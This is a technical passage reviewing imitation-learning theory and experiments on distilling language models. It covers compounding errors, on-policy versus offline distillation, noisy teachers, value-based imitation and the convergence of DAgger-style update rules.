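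Given these bounds, a long horizon alone is a poor reason to expect DAgger to do better. The bounds don't prove that DAgger is worse, because they are upper bounds, and Foster and colleagues describe the factor of H in DAgger's bound for shared weights as spurious.

### When expert labels do not help

Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive algorithm can remove the remaining dependence on H for every task when every step can earn reward. Their counterexample has two states, and each run stays in the state where it starts. In the common state, no action earns a reward. One run in 56n starts in the rare state, where one of two actions earns a point at every step and the expert always chooses it.

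Over n training runs, the learner has less than a 2% chance of seeing the rare state. If it doesn't see the state, it has to guess which action earns points, and a wrong guess loses H points whenever the state comes up. The expected loss is on the order of H/n, even though μ is only 1, since a single wrong action loses a single point. Expert labels don't help because nothing the learner does can take it to the rare state. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is an unusual kind of prompt. The student will not learn how to answer it from more rollouts on the usual prompts.

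Foster and colleagues also construct tasks in which interaction helps enormously for reasons other than the horizon. One task has only two steps. The expert's first move is random and very complicated, but its second is easy to learn and can correct a bad first move. A learner restricted to demonstrations needs a huge number of them to copy the first move, while DAgger can get the first move wrong and learn the correction from a few runs. In another task, the learner could find out which of two possible experts it is copying by visiting a state that the expert never visits. An algorithm designed to visit that state identifies the expert almost immediately, but DAgger is not designed to do this. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived.

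### Teachers that sample

The proof above fails for a teacher that samples its tokens, because over a long answer ρ is close to 1 even for a perfect copy. Foster and colleagues use a different argument for this case, and their bound, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, is

$$J(\pi^E) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\sigma^2 \cdot D_H^2} + R \cdot D_H^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^E}\left[\left(V^E_t(s_t)-Q^E_t(s_t,a_t)\right)^2\right]$$

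The variance σ² measures how much the expert's random choices change its expected reward. It can't exceed the variance of the total reward, which is 0.09 for an expert that passes 90% of the time. So with a pass/fail reward there is still no explicit dependence on length.

Learning is slower, however, because the first term contains the square root of $D_H^2$. Since $D_H^2$ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, halving the loss can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step gives a reward, σ² can be as large as H², so the number of demonstrations required can grow with the square of the horizon. Interaction does not remove this worst case. The number grows only linearly with the horizon if no single action can change the expert's expected reward by more than a fixed amount in either direction.

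### Where length mattered in the experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks. Each student had the same architecture as its expert, so an exact copy was possible. They scaled the rewards so that the total did not increase with the length of the run.

Experiments in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and Beamrider, an Atari game where the player shoots enemy ships, used runs of 50 to 500 steps. For a given number of demonstrations, run length made little difference in Walker2d, and longer runs slightly reduced the loss in Beamrider, perhaps because each demonstration contained more data. In a simple driving game, the loss rose slightly with run length.

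The fourth task was to complete a sequence of brackets of three kinds, closing them all in the right order. The student and the expert were small versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and a valid sequence earned 1 point. Here the loss clearly grew with the horizon.

Foster and colleagues explain that longer bracket sequences are harder and need a more complex policy, so $D_H^2$ is larger for the same number of demonstrations. To support this, they multiplied together the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, a rough measure of complexity. The logarithm of this product grew with length, and much faster for brackets than for the driving game. This evidence is indirect and comes from two tasks, but the explanation is plausible. Walking 500 steps takes little more skill than walking 50, whereas a 500-line program is usually harder to write than a 50-line one. The bracket task is also the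 only one of the four that resembles writing text.

The bound can still grow with the horizon, because $D_H^2$ can grow with it. The forward KL divergence over a whole response is the sum of the average gaps at each token. If a student stays 0.001 away from its teacher at every token, the total is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 10 for 10,000. Since $D_H^2$ is at most the KL divergence, the bound for a deterministic teacher and a pass/fail reward is 0.4 for 100 tokens and 40 for 10,000. The second bound is meaningless, because the student can lose at most 1. Imperfect training also makes the bound grow with length, because the theorem counts the leftover loss per demonstration, not per token. A student too small to represent its teacher will have some leftover loss however many demonstrations it sees.

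So a bound that does not grow with length requires the error per token to fall as answers get longer. Foster and colleagues expect that when errors do amplify in language models, the cause is difficulty in reducing $D_H^2$, due for instance to the architecture, data or optimizer, rather than a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

### Measurements in language models

Researchers on text generation use the term "exposure bias" for the mismatch between training a model on human text and having it continue its own text. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured it in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue to a total length of up to 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, stood in for the expert. They compared the model's error on its own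 text with its error on the original text.

The accumulated error grew faster than the sequence length, and Arora and colleagues call the growth near-quadratic. But the largest accumulated error they list is only about 1.7 times the linear amount predicted from the error rate on Wikipedia text. At 512 tokens, the quadratic bound allows 512 times the linear amount.

The excess also depended on how the model chose its tokens. Always taking the most likely token gave 61%, and the model often got stuck repeating a sentence. Ordinary sampling gave 39%, and sampling with extra randomness gave 25%. The weights were the same each time, so training cannot explain the differences. Foster and colleagues' theorem concerns a student that samples from the distribution it learned, so 39% is the relevant figure. That figure is still an imperfect test, because the model had not trained on the stand-in expert's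 text and the stand-in may be unreliable on strange passages. Arora and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by He and colleagues, which found that language models can recover from their own errors.

They found that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts held-out text, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error on human text but only 0.40 with the average error on the model's own text, so a developer who tracks only perplexity could miss the drift.

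Sinha and colleagues tested newer models on a task with one right answer at every turn. The model has a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. On each turn, it gets one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, the chance that Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models tested, had made no mistakes fell below 50%. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

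So accuracy fell over the turns, which is worse than the constant accuracy LeCun assumed. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An old error therefore did not count again, and the fall in accuracy came from new errors.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, so length alone did not make them inaccurate. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The paper calls this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. One possible explanation is that models are trained to continue text plausibly, and more mistakes are a plausible continuation of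 a history full of them.

Self-conditioning may also happen in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed agent runs from three benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled it. These judgments are subjective, and they don't show how often agents recovered from errors, since the sample contained only failures.

Self-conditioning is compatible with Foster and colleagues' theorem, which limits the chance of a first mistake and assumes the worst about what happens after it. The experiment does not test that limit, because none of the models had learned the adding task by copying an expert's runs. It does show that models can do badly after a first mistake. If the coding agent edits the wrong file at turn 5, that mistake stays in its history for the remaining 35 turns.

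The effect isn't universal. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task rather than produce a plausible continuation. But the models' context also excluded their reasoning from earlier turns, and the reasoning traces they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Showing an ordinary model only the most recent turns also improved its accuracy, without further training.

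## Why does on-policy distillation often beat training on fixed demonstrations?

In practice, students that train on their own rollouts often score higher than students fine-tuned on the teacher's text. This is puzzling because Foster and colleagues' theorem shows that, under its assumptions, a student can match its teacher by training on the teacher's text alone, however long the answers are. But the theorem assumes that the student can represent the teacher exactly, which a small model copying a large one usually can't. It also counts a student as successful even if it copies the teacher's mistakes.

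Recent theory offers three explanations. The student may be too limited to copy the teacher. The teacher may make random mistakes that a good student should leave out. Or the student may do better by learning how much each action is worth, which can be simpler than learning what the teacher does.

### How a token loss can pick the wrong student

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study students that cannot represent their teacher. They ask how close a training method gets to the best student available, using the squared Hellinger distance between whole responses. With unlimited data, a method has approximation ratio $C$ if

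$$D_H^2(\text{trained student}, \text{teacher}) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_H^2(\pi, \text{teacher})$$

For SFT, they prove that $C$ can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, H.

Answer length can change which student SFT selects. Suppose the teacher has one fixed answer of 1,000 tokens for each prompt, and only two students are available. Student A always gives the teacher's answer, except on one prompt in 1,000, where it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.1. Student B gives the teacher's answer 37% of the time on every prompt. A is clearly the better copy, but SFT selects B because B's average loss is lower. A's loss on the rare prompt is 1,000 × ln 10, or about 2,300, which averages out to 2.3 per prompt, while B's loss is −ln 0.37, or about 1, on every prompt. If the answers had 100 tokens, A's average loss would be 0.23 and SFT would select A.

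The logarithm has no lower limit, so one very improbable demonstration can outweigh 999 good ones. Rohatgi and colleagues show that another offline method, the ρ-estimator, avoids this. It compares two candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to a whole demonstration, converted to a number between −1 and 1. In the example, A's failure on the rare prompt counts as at most 1 against it, and A wins easily. The method's approximation ratio is constant regardless of length. But it requires finding the candidate with the best result in its worst comparison against another candidate, which is impractical for large networks.

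A computationally efficient method that does equally well may not exist. For a simplified kind of language model, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve a ratio that stays far below every positive power of H. The proof assumes that learning parities with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. The result doesn't rule out ratios such as $\sqrt{H}$, and it doesn't cover learners with access to the teacher's probabilities, which most distillation methods have.

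It is also unclear how much interaction helps here. In the two-student example, scoring the students' own text would favor A, because B writes something the teacher wouldn't 63% of the time. But Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a ratio of order H is unavoidable for any method that chooses the student's behavior one step at a time without looking ahead, including Forward, an early interactive algorithm that trains a separate policy for each step.

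That result is most meaningful when each step has its own weights, whereas a transformer uses the same weights at every step. Also, in the task used for the proof, the best student's squared distance from the teacher is $2^{-H}$. At 40 steps, that is about one part in a trillion, so a student with 40 times that squared distance would still be excellent. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive methods can avoid the factor of H. Their results explain how SFT can fail with a small student, but they don't explain why on-policy distillation would succeed.

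### Good answers that the teacher rarely gives

The ρ-estimator needs no interaction, so in theory a student can get close to the teacher without it. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) conclude that interaction helps by finding students with a high reward, whether or not they resemble the teacher. To rule out compounding errors, they treat a whole response as a single action (H = 1).

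Suppose a coding teacher fixes a certain kind of bug with a dense rewrite 99% of the time and with a longer, step-by-step patch the other 1%. Both work. The student can't produce the rewrite. It can write only the step-by-step patch or a similar-looking patch that fails, and it hasn't yet learned which one works. Demonstrations show it the working patch only about once in every 100 examples of the bug. If the student instead writes one of the patches and the teacher scores it, a single query is enough to identify the working patch, because the teacher gives that patch a probability of 1% and the failing one a probability of zero.

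Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a lower bound. Let $\pi^*$ be the best available student and define the coverage coefficient as

$$C^E = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^E(y \mid x)}$$

In the example, it is 100. For any offline method that learns from $N$ demonstrations, there is a task on which the expected loss is at least of the order of

$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{C^E \ln|\Pi|}{N}\right\}$$

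even though both the teacher and the best student are perfect. If the student can represent the teacher, the coefficient is 1 and the obstacle disappears.

The corresponding guarantee for interaction depends on how often the untrained student, rather than the teacher, writes the good answers. That is usually an improvement, since a student's own text is more likely to be within its abilities. But if the student never writes the working patch, the teacher can't score it. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues analyze also collects all its text from the untrained student, without fresh rollouts during training. So the theory supports having the teacher score student-written text, but not necessarily text from the current student.

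### When the teacher's other preferences mislead

A teacher's probabilities reflect more than correctness. They also depend on length, tone and the choice between equally good methods. Zhang and colleagues split the teacher's score for a response into three parts:

$$\ln \pi^E(y \mid x) = \alpha\, r(x,y) + h(x,y) + b(x)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\alpha$ is how strongly the score rises with the reward, $h$ covers all the teacher's other preferences, and $b$ depends only on the prompt. If a student's average score is within $\epsilon$ of the highest any available student can get, then its expected reward is at most $(\epsilon + \delta)/\alpha$ below that of the available student with the highest expected reward. The term $\delta$ is the most by which the average $h$ of a student with such a score can exceed that of the highest-reward student.

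The bound is small if the teacher has few preferences beyond correctness, or if it has strong ones that the student cannot act on. For instance, a preference for short proofs does no harm if every student that gets the right answer needs a long proof.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which each response is a point $(x, y)$ on a plane. A response earns a reward of 1 if $y$ is at least 0, whatever the value of $x$. The teacher's responses form a round cloud centered at (−2, 2), and each student's responses form a cloud of the same shape that can move only along a certain line.

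- One student can only move up and down, with its center at $x = 0$. Its closest match to the teacher is at (0, 2), where it earns 0.977.
- The other must keep $x$ and $y$ equal. Its closest match is at (0, 0), where it earns 0.5. It could have earned 0.977 at (2, 2), but that would have moved it farther from the teacher horizontally.

The example shows when imitation works, but it gives no reason to prefer interaction. Forward and reverse KL are equal for two clouds of the same shape, so SFT with enough demonstrations would put both students in exactly the same places as on-policy distillation.

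Real models can differ greatly in ways that don't affect the reward. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, a very large reasoning model, with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, on problems from the American math competition AIME. Differences in answer length alone put the two distributions 30 percentage points apart, and the models' rates of using the word "wait" differed almost as much. Their accuracy differed by only 5.5 points.

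The choice of teacher can matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with two different 7-billion-parameter teachers. The student started at 25.0% on AIME. It reached 32.8% with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as its teacher, but only 27.1% with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Estimates of the bound above were also much lower for the Skywork teacher. This fits the theory, but the Skywork teacher may simply be better at math. The estimates also relied on checkpoints from the finished runs, so the researchers could not have used them to pick the better teacher in advance.

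### Training with a teacher the student can copy

If the student's limitations explain the advantage of on-policy distillation, that advantage should disappear when the student can represent the teacher. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training the teacher from a base model with reinforcement learning and starting the student from the same base model. The two share an architecture and differ only in their weights, so the student can represent the teacher exactly.

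They did this for three tasks. In Countdown, a model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and DeepScaleR of harder math problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens in training. On all three, SFT on the teacher's answers matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train. There was no sign of compounding errors, even with thousands of tokens per answer.

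SFT did much worse with demonstrations from other sources. For Countdown these were the dataset's solutions, and for GSM8K they were answers from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model that gets over 95% of the problems right. After training on the larger model's answers, the student also lost more than 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with at most 0.5 when the teacher was made from the student's own base model.

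So a worse-matched teacher can produce a worse student, even if its answers are better. But these runs don't show that on-policy distillation does better with mismatched sources, because Zhang and colleagues did not try it with them. For that claim, they rely on earlier studies that distilled large models into small ones.

### Noise that spreads through a demonstration

A student may be able to copy its teacher perfectly and still be better off not doing so. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a teacher that follows a good policy most of the time but sometimes acts at random:

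$$\pi^E_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\pi^E + \eta\,\nu$$

At each step, the teacher follows the clean policy $\pi^E$ with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise samples an action from the noise $\nu$. The student learns from this noisy teacher but must match $\pi^E$, which is a harder goal than the one in Foster and colleagues' theorem.

Suppose that 1% of the teacher's token choices are noise and that each answer has 1,000 tokens. Then only about one demonstration in 23,000 contains no noise. Many demonstrations start clean, but only about one in 8,500 is still clean after 900 tokens. A student that avoids the noise must continue from these long, clean prefixes, which it rarely saw in training.

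Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can therefore grow as $(1-\eta)^{-H}$. Their full expression gives about a 24,000-fold increase for these numbers. No offline method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, even if it is given the noise level and the distribution $\nu$. For the coding agent, with 40 turns and noise in 1% of them, the factor is only about 1.5. It becomes enormous when the number of steps is much larger than the average number it takes for a mistake to occur.

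In the worst case, the student learns nothing about clean prefixes from noisy ones. Real mistakes are often less damaging. For example, the rest of a program may be just as instructive after a typo in a comment. The exponential worst case applies to mistakes that make everything after them useless for training.

Interaction prevents the teacher's mistakes from spreading. The student writes the prefix, and the teacher's suggestion for the next token isn't added to it, so the teacher can give a bad label at token 5 and still give a good one at token 6. When the clean teacher is deterministic, 1% noise loosens the guarantee by only about 2%, whatever the length of the answer.

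### How NAIL works

Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL (Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning), builds on this. In its theoretical form, it works as follows:

1. Give every candidate policy the same weight.
2. Run a mixture of the candidates, in proportion to their weights.
3. Ask the noisy teacher for an action in every state of that run.
4. Add the known noise to each candidate's predictions, and raise the weights of the candidates that predicted the teacher's actions best.
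5. Repeat from step 2. After $n$ rounds, return the mixture from a randomly chosen round.

Up to constants, the expected squared Hellinger distance from the clean teacher is at most

$$\frac{H}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi|}{n}}$$

so the number of rounds grows with the square of the horizon instead of exponentially. A variant called NAILGUN doesn't need to know the noise. It requires a deterministic clean teacher and a limit on the noise, so that the right action stands out from the random ones. Its bound does not depend on H at all.

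Keeping a weight for every possible setting of a neural network is impossible in practice, so for their experiments Sriraman and colleagues trained the student by gradient descent and kept one idea from the theory. During training, the student writes its most likely token at every step, and gradient descent then moves its full distribution at each of those prefixes toward the teacher's. In standard on-policy distillation, the student samples its tokens at random. They compared both approaches, each with forward and reverse KL, to SFT.

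### What happened with noisy teachers

The first task was to add 31 digits modulo 7, writing down the running total after each one. The teacher and student were small transformers. In the noisy condition, the teacher had a 20% chance of picking a random digit at each step, and after its first wrong digit it picked all the remaining ones at random. Only about 0.3% of the demonstrations were correct throughout.

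NAIL reached perfect accuracy with either direction of KL. SFT learned nothing from three million noisy demonstrations, as the theory suggests, but standard on-policy distillation also failed. The teacher in this experiment also gave random labels after any mistake in the *student's* text, so sampling the student's tokens soon made the teacher's labels useless. Sampling hurt only when it was more than slightly random.

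With no noise in the demonstrations, SFT learned fastest. A little noise helped SFT in some intermediate cases, perhaps because it exposed the student to unusual prefixes.

The second experiment used GSM8K, with a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter version as the student. Sriraman and colleagues added noise by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. The teacher solved 60% of the test problems at temperature 1, but at temperature 4 it solved none and often wrote gibberish. Students trained on the noisy teacher with SFT or standard on-policy distillation also scored zero, while those trained with NAIL rose above their starting score of 9%.

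At temperature 1, every on-policy method did far better than SFT, and the best reached about 40%. This is the advantage usually seen in practice, but noise may explain little of it. The student had about a quarter of the teacher's parameters, and Sriraman and colleagues call the setting likely misspecified.

These results cast doubt on noise as an explanation for the success of on-policy distillation as developers normally use it. Noise heavy enough to ruin SFT also ruined the standard on-policy method. The experiments do give good reason to make student rollouts less random when the teacher is unreliable.

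### Learning what an action is worth

Imitation can also require a student to learn more than it needs. If a bug has 100 equally good fixes, the teacher may choose among them for reasons that don't affect the outcome. A student that copies the teacher has to learn those reasons, even though it could earn the same reward by knowing only that all 100 fixes work.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study students that learn the teacher's value function, the expected reward $Q^E_t(s,a)$ from the performance difference lemma. They describe tasks in which a set of two candidate value functions is sure to contain the teacher's, while a set of policies sure to contain the teacher's policy would have to be exponentially large.

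Their algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), never sees any rewards. It trains a policy for the first step, then for the second, and so on. At each step it does the following:

1. Run the policies learned so far, to reach typical states for this step, and ask the teacher for an action in each.
2. Find the candidate value function under which the teacher's actions look most superior to the student's.
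3. Shift the student's probabilities toward actions with a high value under that function.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the average of the resulting policies.

Training repeatedly searches a set of candidate value functions for one under which the student does much worse than the teacher, and updates the student until the gap is small for every candidate. The true value function is one of the candidates, so the gap is small under it too. By the performance difference lemma, the student's expected reward must then be close to the teacher's.

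If the total reward is at most 1, OVI needs on the order of $H^5/\epsilon^4$ expert labels to guarantee a reward within $\epsilon$ of the teacher's, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $H = 40$ turns and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about a trillion labels. Viano and colleagues also present variants that need fewer.

This approach requires interaction because a student that chooses actions only by their value may reach states the teacher never visits. Suppose two first moves are equally good, but the teacher always goes left. The student picks each move half the time. When it goes right, it reaches a state where one action succeeds and the other fails, and no demonstration shows which one succeeds. The student has to guess, so it loses a quarter of the reward on average, however many demonstrations it has. Querying the teacher once in that state would solve the problem.

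Viano and colleagues prove that a broad class of offline methods that derive their policies from value functions can lose this much even with unlimited data. They also prove that the number of demonstrations *any* offline method needs can grow with the number of states if the learner knows only a small set of candidate value functions.

In experiments on four simulated control tasks, the teacher was a network with two layers of 64 units, and the students had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Behavior cloning and DAgger both did well with 64 units per layer but got worse as the student shrank, while OVI still performed well with only two. In a separate artificial task, OVI eventually matched the teacher's reward, although its behavior became no more similar to the teacher's.

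Viano and colleagues did not test OVI on language models. Applying it to text would require a network that estimates the chance of success after each token, similar to the process reward models that some developers use to grade partial solutions. Standard on-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, not its values, so OVI can't explain the results that developers already get. In the control tasks, DAgger also trained students on states they reached themselves, but that alone was not enough for the small students to succeed.

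### The dispute over teachers made by reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from interaction when the teacher was made by applying reinforcement learning to the student's own base model. But Sriraman and colleagues state that on-policy distillation does beat SFT in practice with such teachers, and this is a large part of their case for attributing its advantage to noise rather than to a limited student.

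However, they don't test this claim but cite Thinking Machines' essay and the paper that introduced GKD. Their closest experiment is the addition task without noise, in which the student could represent the teacher. SFT learned fastest there, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues.

*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that both sides may be partly right. On-policy distillation beat its offline counterpart for every pairing of teacher and student, but by less than one point when the two shared a base model. A benefit that small could easily show up in one study and not in another. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) offers a possible reason for the small benefit. When the teacher is the student's base model after reinforcement learning, the student's tokens remain familiar to the teacher throughout training. Prefixes written by the student and by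 the teacher should then be similar, so it matters less which the student trains on.

The largest difference in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, 28.4 points, came from a case that neither side's explanation obviously covers. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 14 billion, so the student was probably not too small to copy the teacher. Instead, the student seems to have done worse because it was already better than the teacher and copied it too well. A single pass of SFT on the small teacher's answers brought every student, including the largest, down to about the teacher's score.

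To settle the dispute, an experiment would have to vary the student's limitations and the teacher's noise separately. The two explanations predict different gaps between on-policy distillation and SFT:

| Setup | If the student's limits are the cause | If the teacher's noise is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model, little noise | No gap | No gap |
| Same base model, more noise | No gap | A gap that grows with answer length |
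| Smaller student, little noise | A gap | No gap |

A substantial gap in the first row would be evidence against both explanations and would suggest another cause, such as how easy each method is to train. Another test would be to discard every demonstration with a wrong answer before SFT. If noise causes the gap, this should remove much of it, but a student too small to copy the teacher would still struggle with the correct demonstrations.

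On-policy students usually receive the teacher's probabilities, while SFT students see only the tokens the teacher wrote, so an apparent benefit of student-written prefixes may come from richer feedback instead. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) avoids this problem. Its students all start from the same checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the on-policy and off-policy runs differ only in which model writes the text. It also varies the direction of the KL, the learning rate and the random seed. Its teachers come from the same model family as the students but may not share their base model. Replacing them with a version of the student trained by reinforcement learning would test the disputed case directly.

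Longer tasks would make the test more informative. In all three of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the model gives a single answer to a math problem. In a 40-turn coding run, the student's actions also change the files and error messages it sees next, so its prefixes could drift from the teacher's even if both models started from the same weights.

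## Is on-policy distillation a no-regret algorithm?

Thinking Machines write that their on-policy distillation method draws inspiration from DAgger. DAgger's guarantee depends on its update rule, which fits each new learner to the data from all earlier rounds. On-policy distillation updates the student differently, so the guarantee carries over only if the new rule is also no-regret, meaning that the student's average loss approaches that of the best fixed student in hindsight. Even a method with zero regret can return a bad student.

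### Three update rules

Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues introduced generalized knowledge distillation, or GKD. A share λ of its training responses comes from the current student and the rest from a fixed dataset. At each prefix $s_t$, the method compares the teacher's and student's next-token distributions using a divergence $D$ that the developer chooses, such as forward or reverse KL. Leaving out the averaging over length, the loss is

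$$L(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{dataset}}\Big[\sum_t D(s_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D(s_t)\Big]$$

The gradient holds the student's prefixes fixed, so it omits the effect of the weights θ on which prefixes the student writes.

MiniLLM, a method by Gu and colleagues, takes this effect into account by minimizing the reverse KL of whole responses. Let $a_t$ be the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the sampled token divided by the student's. From the gradient that Song and Zheng give, the update direction is

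$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t R_t\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad R_t = a_t + a_{t+1} + \dots + a_T$$

where $T$ is the length of the response. A token therefore gets credit or blame for all later disagreements as well as its own.

Thinking Machines replace $R_t$ with $a_t$ alone, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. They acknowledge that a positive discount factor is more correct mathematically but did not find that it improved results. On average, their update matches that of GKD with reverse KL and λ = 1.

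Suppose our coding agent names the wrong file at token 10, where $a_{10} = -0.5$, and the later values of $a_t$ add up to −6. Thinking Machines' update gives token 10 a weight of −0.5, while MiniLLM's gives it −6.5. MiniLLM's weight includes the consequences of the mistake, but also disagreements that have nothing to do with token 10. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the worst-case variance bound grows as $T^2$ for the local update and $T^4$ for the whole-response update. At 1,000 tokens, the second bound is about a million times larger.

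### Comparison with DAgger

| | DAgger | GKD | MiniLLM | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps old rollouts? | Yes, all of them | No | No | No |
| Who writes the prefixes? | Learner and expert; the expert's share falls to zero | Student, plus a fixed dataset | Student and teacher, mixed at each token | Student |
| Loss | Disagreement with the expert's action | A chosen divergence at each prefix | Reverse KL of the whole response | Reverse KL at each prefix, estimated from one token |
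| Credit for effects on later prefixes? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Which model does it return? | The best on validation runs | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Not prescribed |

Discarding old rollouts, which DAgger keeps, doesn't necessarily break the proof. A learner that refits completely to the latest round can alternate forever between bad options, as in Swamy's game, but one that takes a small step each round avoids this if the losses are convex. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018) note in *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models* that variants of DAgger that take one gradient step per round, without storing old data, have the same guarantee as the original.

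The no-regret proof fails because a neural network's loss isn't convex, a problem GKD and Thinking Machines' method share with DAgger.

A discount factor of zero is consistent with DAgger, which also treats the states as fixed within each round and relies on further rounds to correct for the learner's changing behavior. MiniLLM is an exception. It is essentially reinforcement learning with the teacher's scores as the reward, so DAgger's proof doesn't apply to it. MiniLLM wouldn't need a regret argument if training found the student with the lowest whole-response KL, but training isn't guaranteed to find it.

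Training partly on text the student didn't generate weakens the guarantee. With λ = 0.5 in GKD, a total loss of ε allows a loss of up to 2ε on the student's own text. MiniLLM samples some tokens from the teacher. Even if it did so for only 1% of tokens, 99.996% of 1,000-token responses would contain at least one teacher token. MiniLLM corrects for this only partially, because it reweights individual tokens and not whole prefixes.

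Replacing the error rate with KL also weakens the guarantee. If the KL at a prefix is $k$, the teacher's and student's probabilities for any set of next tokens differ by at most $\sqrt{k/2}$. A KL of 0.0002 therefore limits the difference to 1 percentage point, and halving that limit requires reducing the KL to a quarter of its value.

### Does the last student converge?

DAgger's guarantee doesn't generally cover the last learner, but distillation developers often deploy that learner because it has had the most training. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) shows that this choice can fail in AggreVaTe, which includes DAgger as a special case.

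In their example, a policy is a single number $x$, which is its action at each of two steps. The first action leads to the state $\theta x$, where $\theta$ is now a fixed property of the task. The expert's action always equals the current state, so the policy's loss for differing from the expert at the second step is $(\theta x - x)^2$. The best policy is $x = 0$, which has zero loss.

Each round fits $x$ to the expert's actions in all the states reached so far, so the new $x$ is θ times the average of the previous values. If θ is 10 and training starts at $x = 1$, the next values are 10, 55 and 220, and the loss rises from 81 to about 3.9 million. If θ is 0.5, the next values are 0.5, 0.375 and 0.3125, and the sequence approaches zero.

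Taking small steps doesn't help when θ is 10. The expert's label at the second step is $10x$, so a step toward the label moves $x$ away from zero. Descending the full gradient of the cost $81x^2$ would move $x$ toward zero, because that gradient includes the effect of $x$ on the state. Ignoring the effect on later states prevents convergence here. If training also scored the first action, as token-level distillation does, the process would still diverge for any θ above 2.

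More generally, θ measures how strongly a change in the policy shifts the training problem, relative to how sharply the loss curves. Cheng and Boots prove that for strongly convex losses, the last policy converges if θ is below 1, and its excess loss after $N$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $N^{2(\theta-1)}$. This bound shrinks as $1/N$ for θ = 0.5 but only as $N^{-0.2}$ for θ = 0.9, where reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many rounds.

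Adding expert demonstrations to the training loss can restore convergence if their weight relative to the learner's data is greater than θ − 1, but it loosens the bound on the final loss. GKD's fixed dataset can serve as these demonstrations if it contains the teacher's text. Mixing in that dataset may therefore make the last student more reliable, even though it weakens the guarantee on the student's own prefixes.

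A transformer's loss isn't convex, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether a particular distillation run will converge. The theorem still gives developers a reason to save earlier checkpoints and compare them on the actual task.

### Zero regret with a bad student

Regret compares students on the prefixes produced during training. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) shows how this comparison can favor the wrong student, even when the teacher's full distribution is available at every prefix.

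Their example has two steps and only two possible students. Each run starts in A or B with equal probability. Going left from A leads to a detour, and every other first move leads to the main road. The table shows each policy's probability of going left, using one set of numbers that fits their construction.

| Policy | Start A | Start B | Detour | Main road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1% | 1% | 0.000001% | 50% |
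| Good student | 1% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 50% |
| Bad student | 99.99% | 1% | 0.000001% | 50% |

The good student acts very differently from the teacher on the detour, but it rarely takes it. The bad student almost always takes the detour from A, which the teacher almost never does, and then copies the teacher perfectly. The reverse KL over a whole run is 0.10 for the good student and 2.30 for the bad one.

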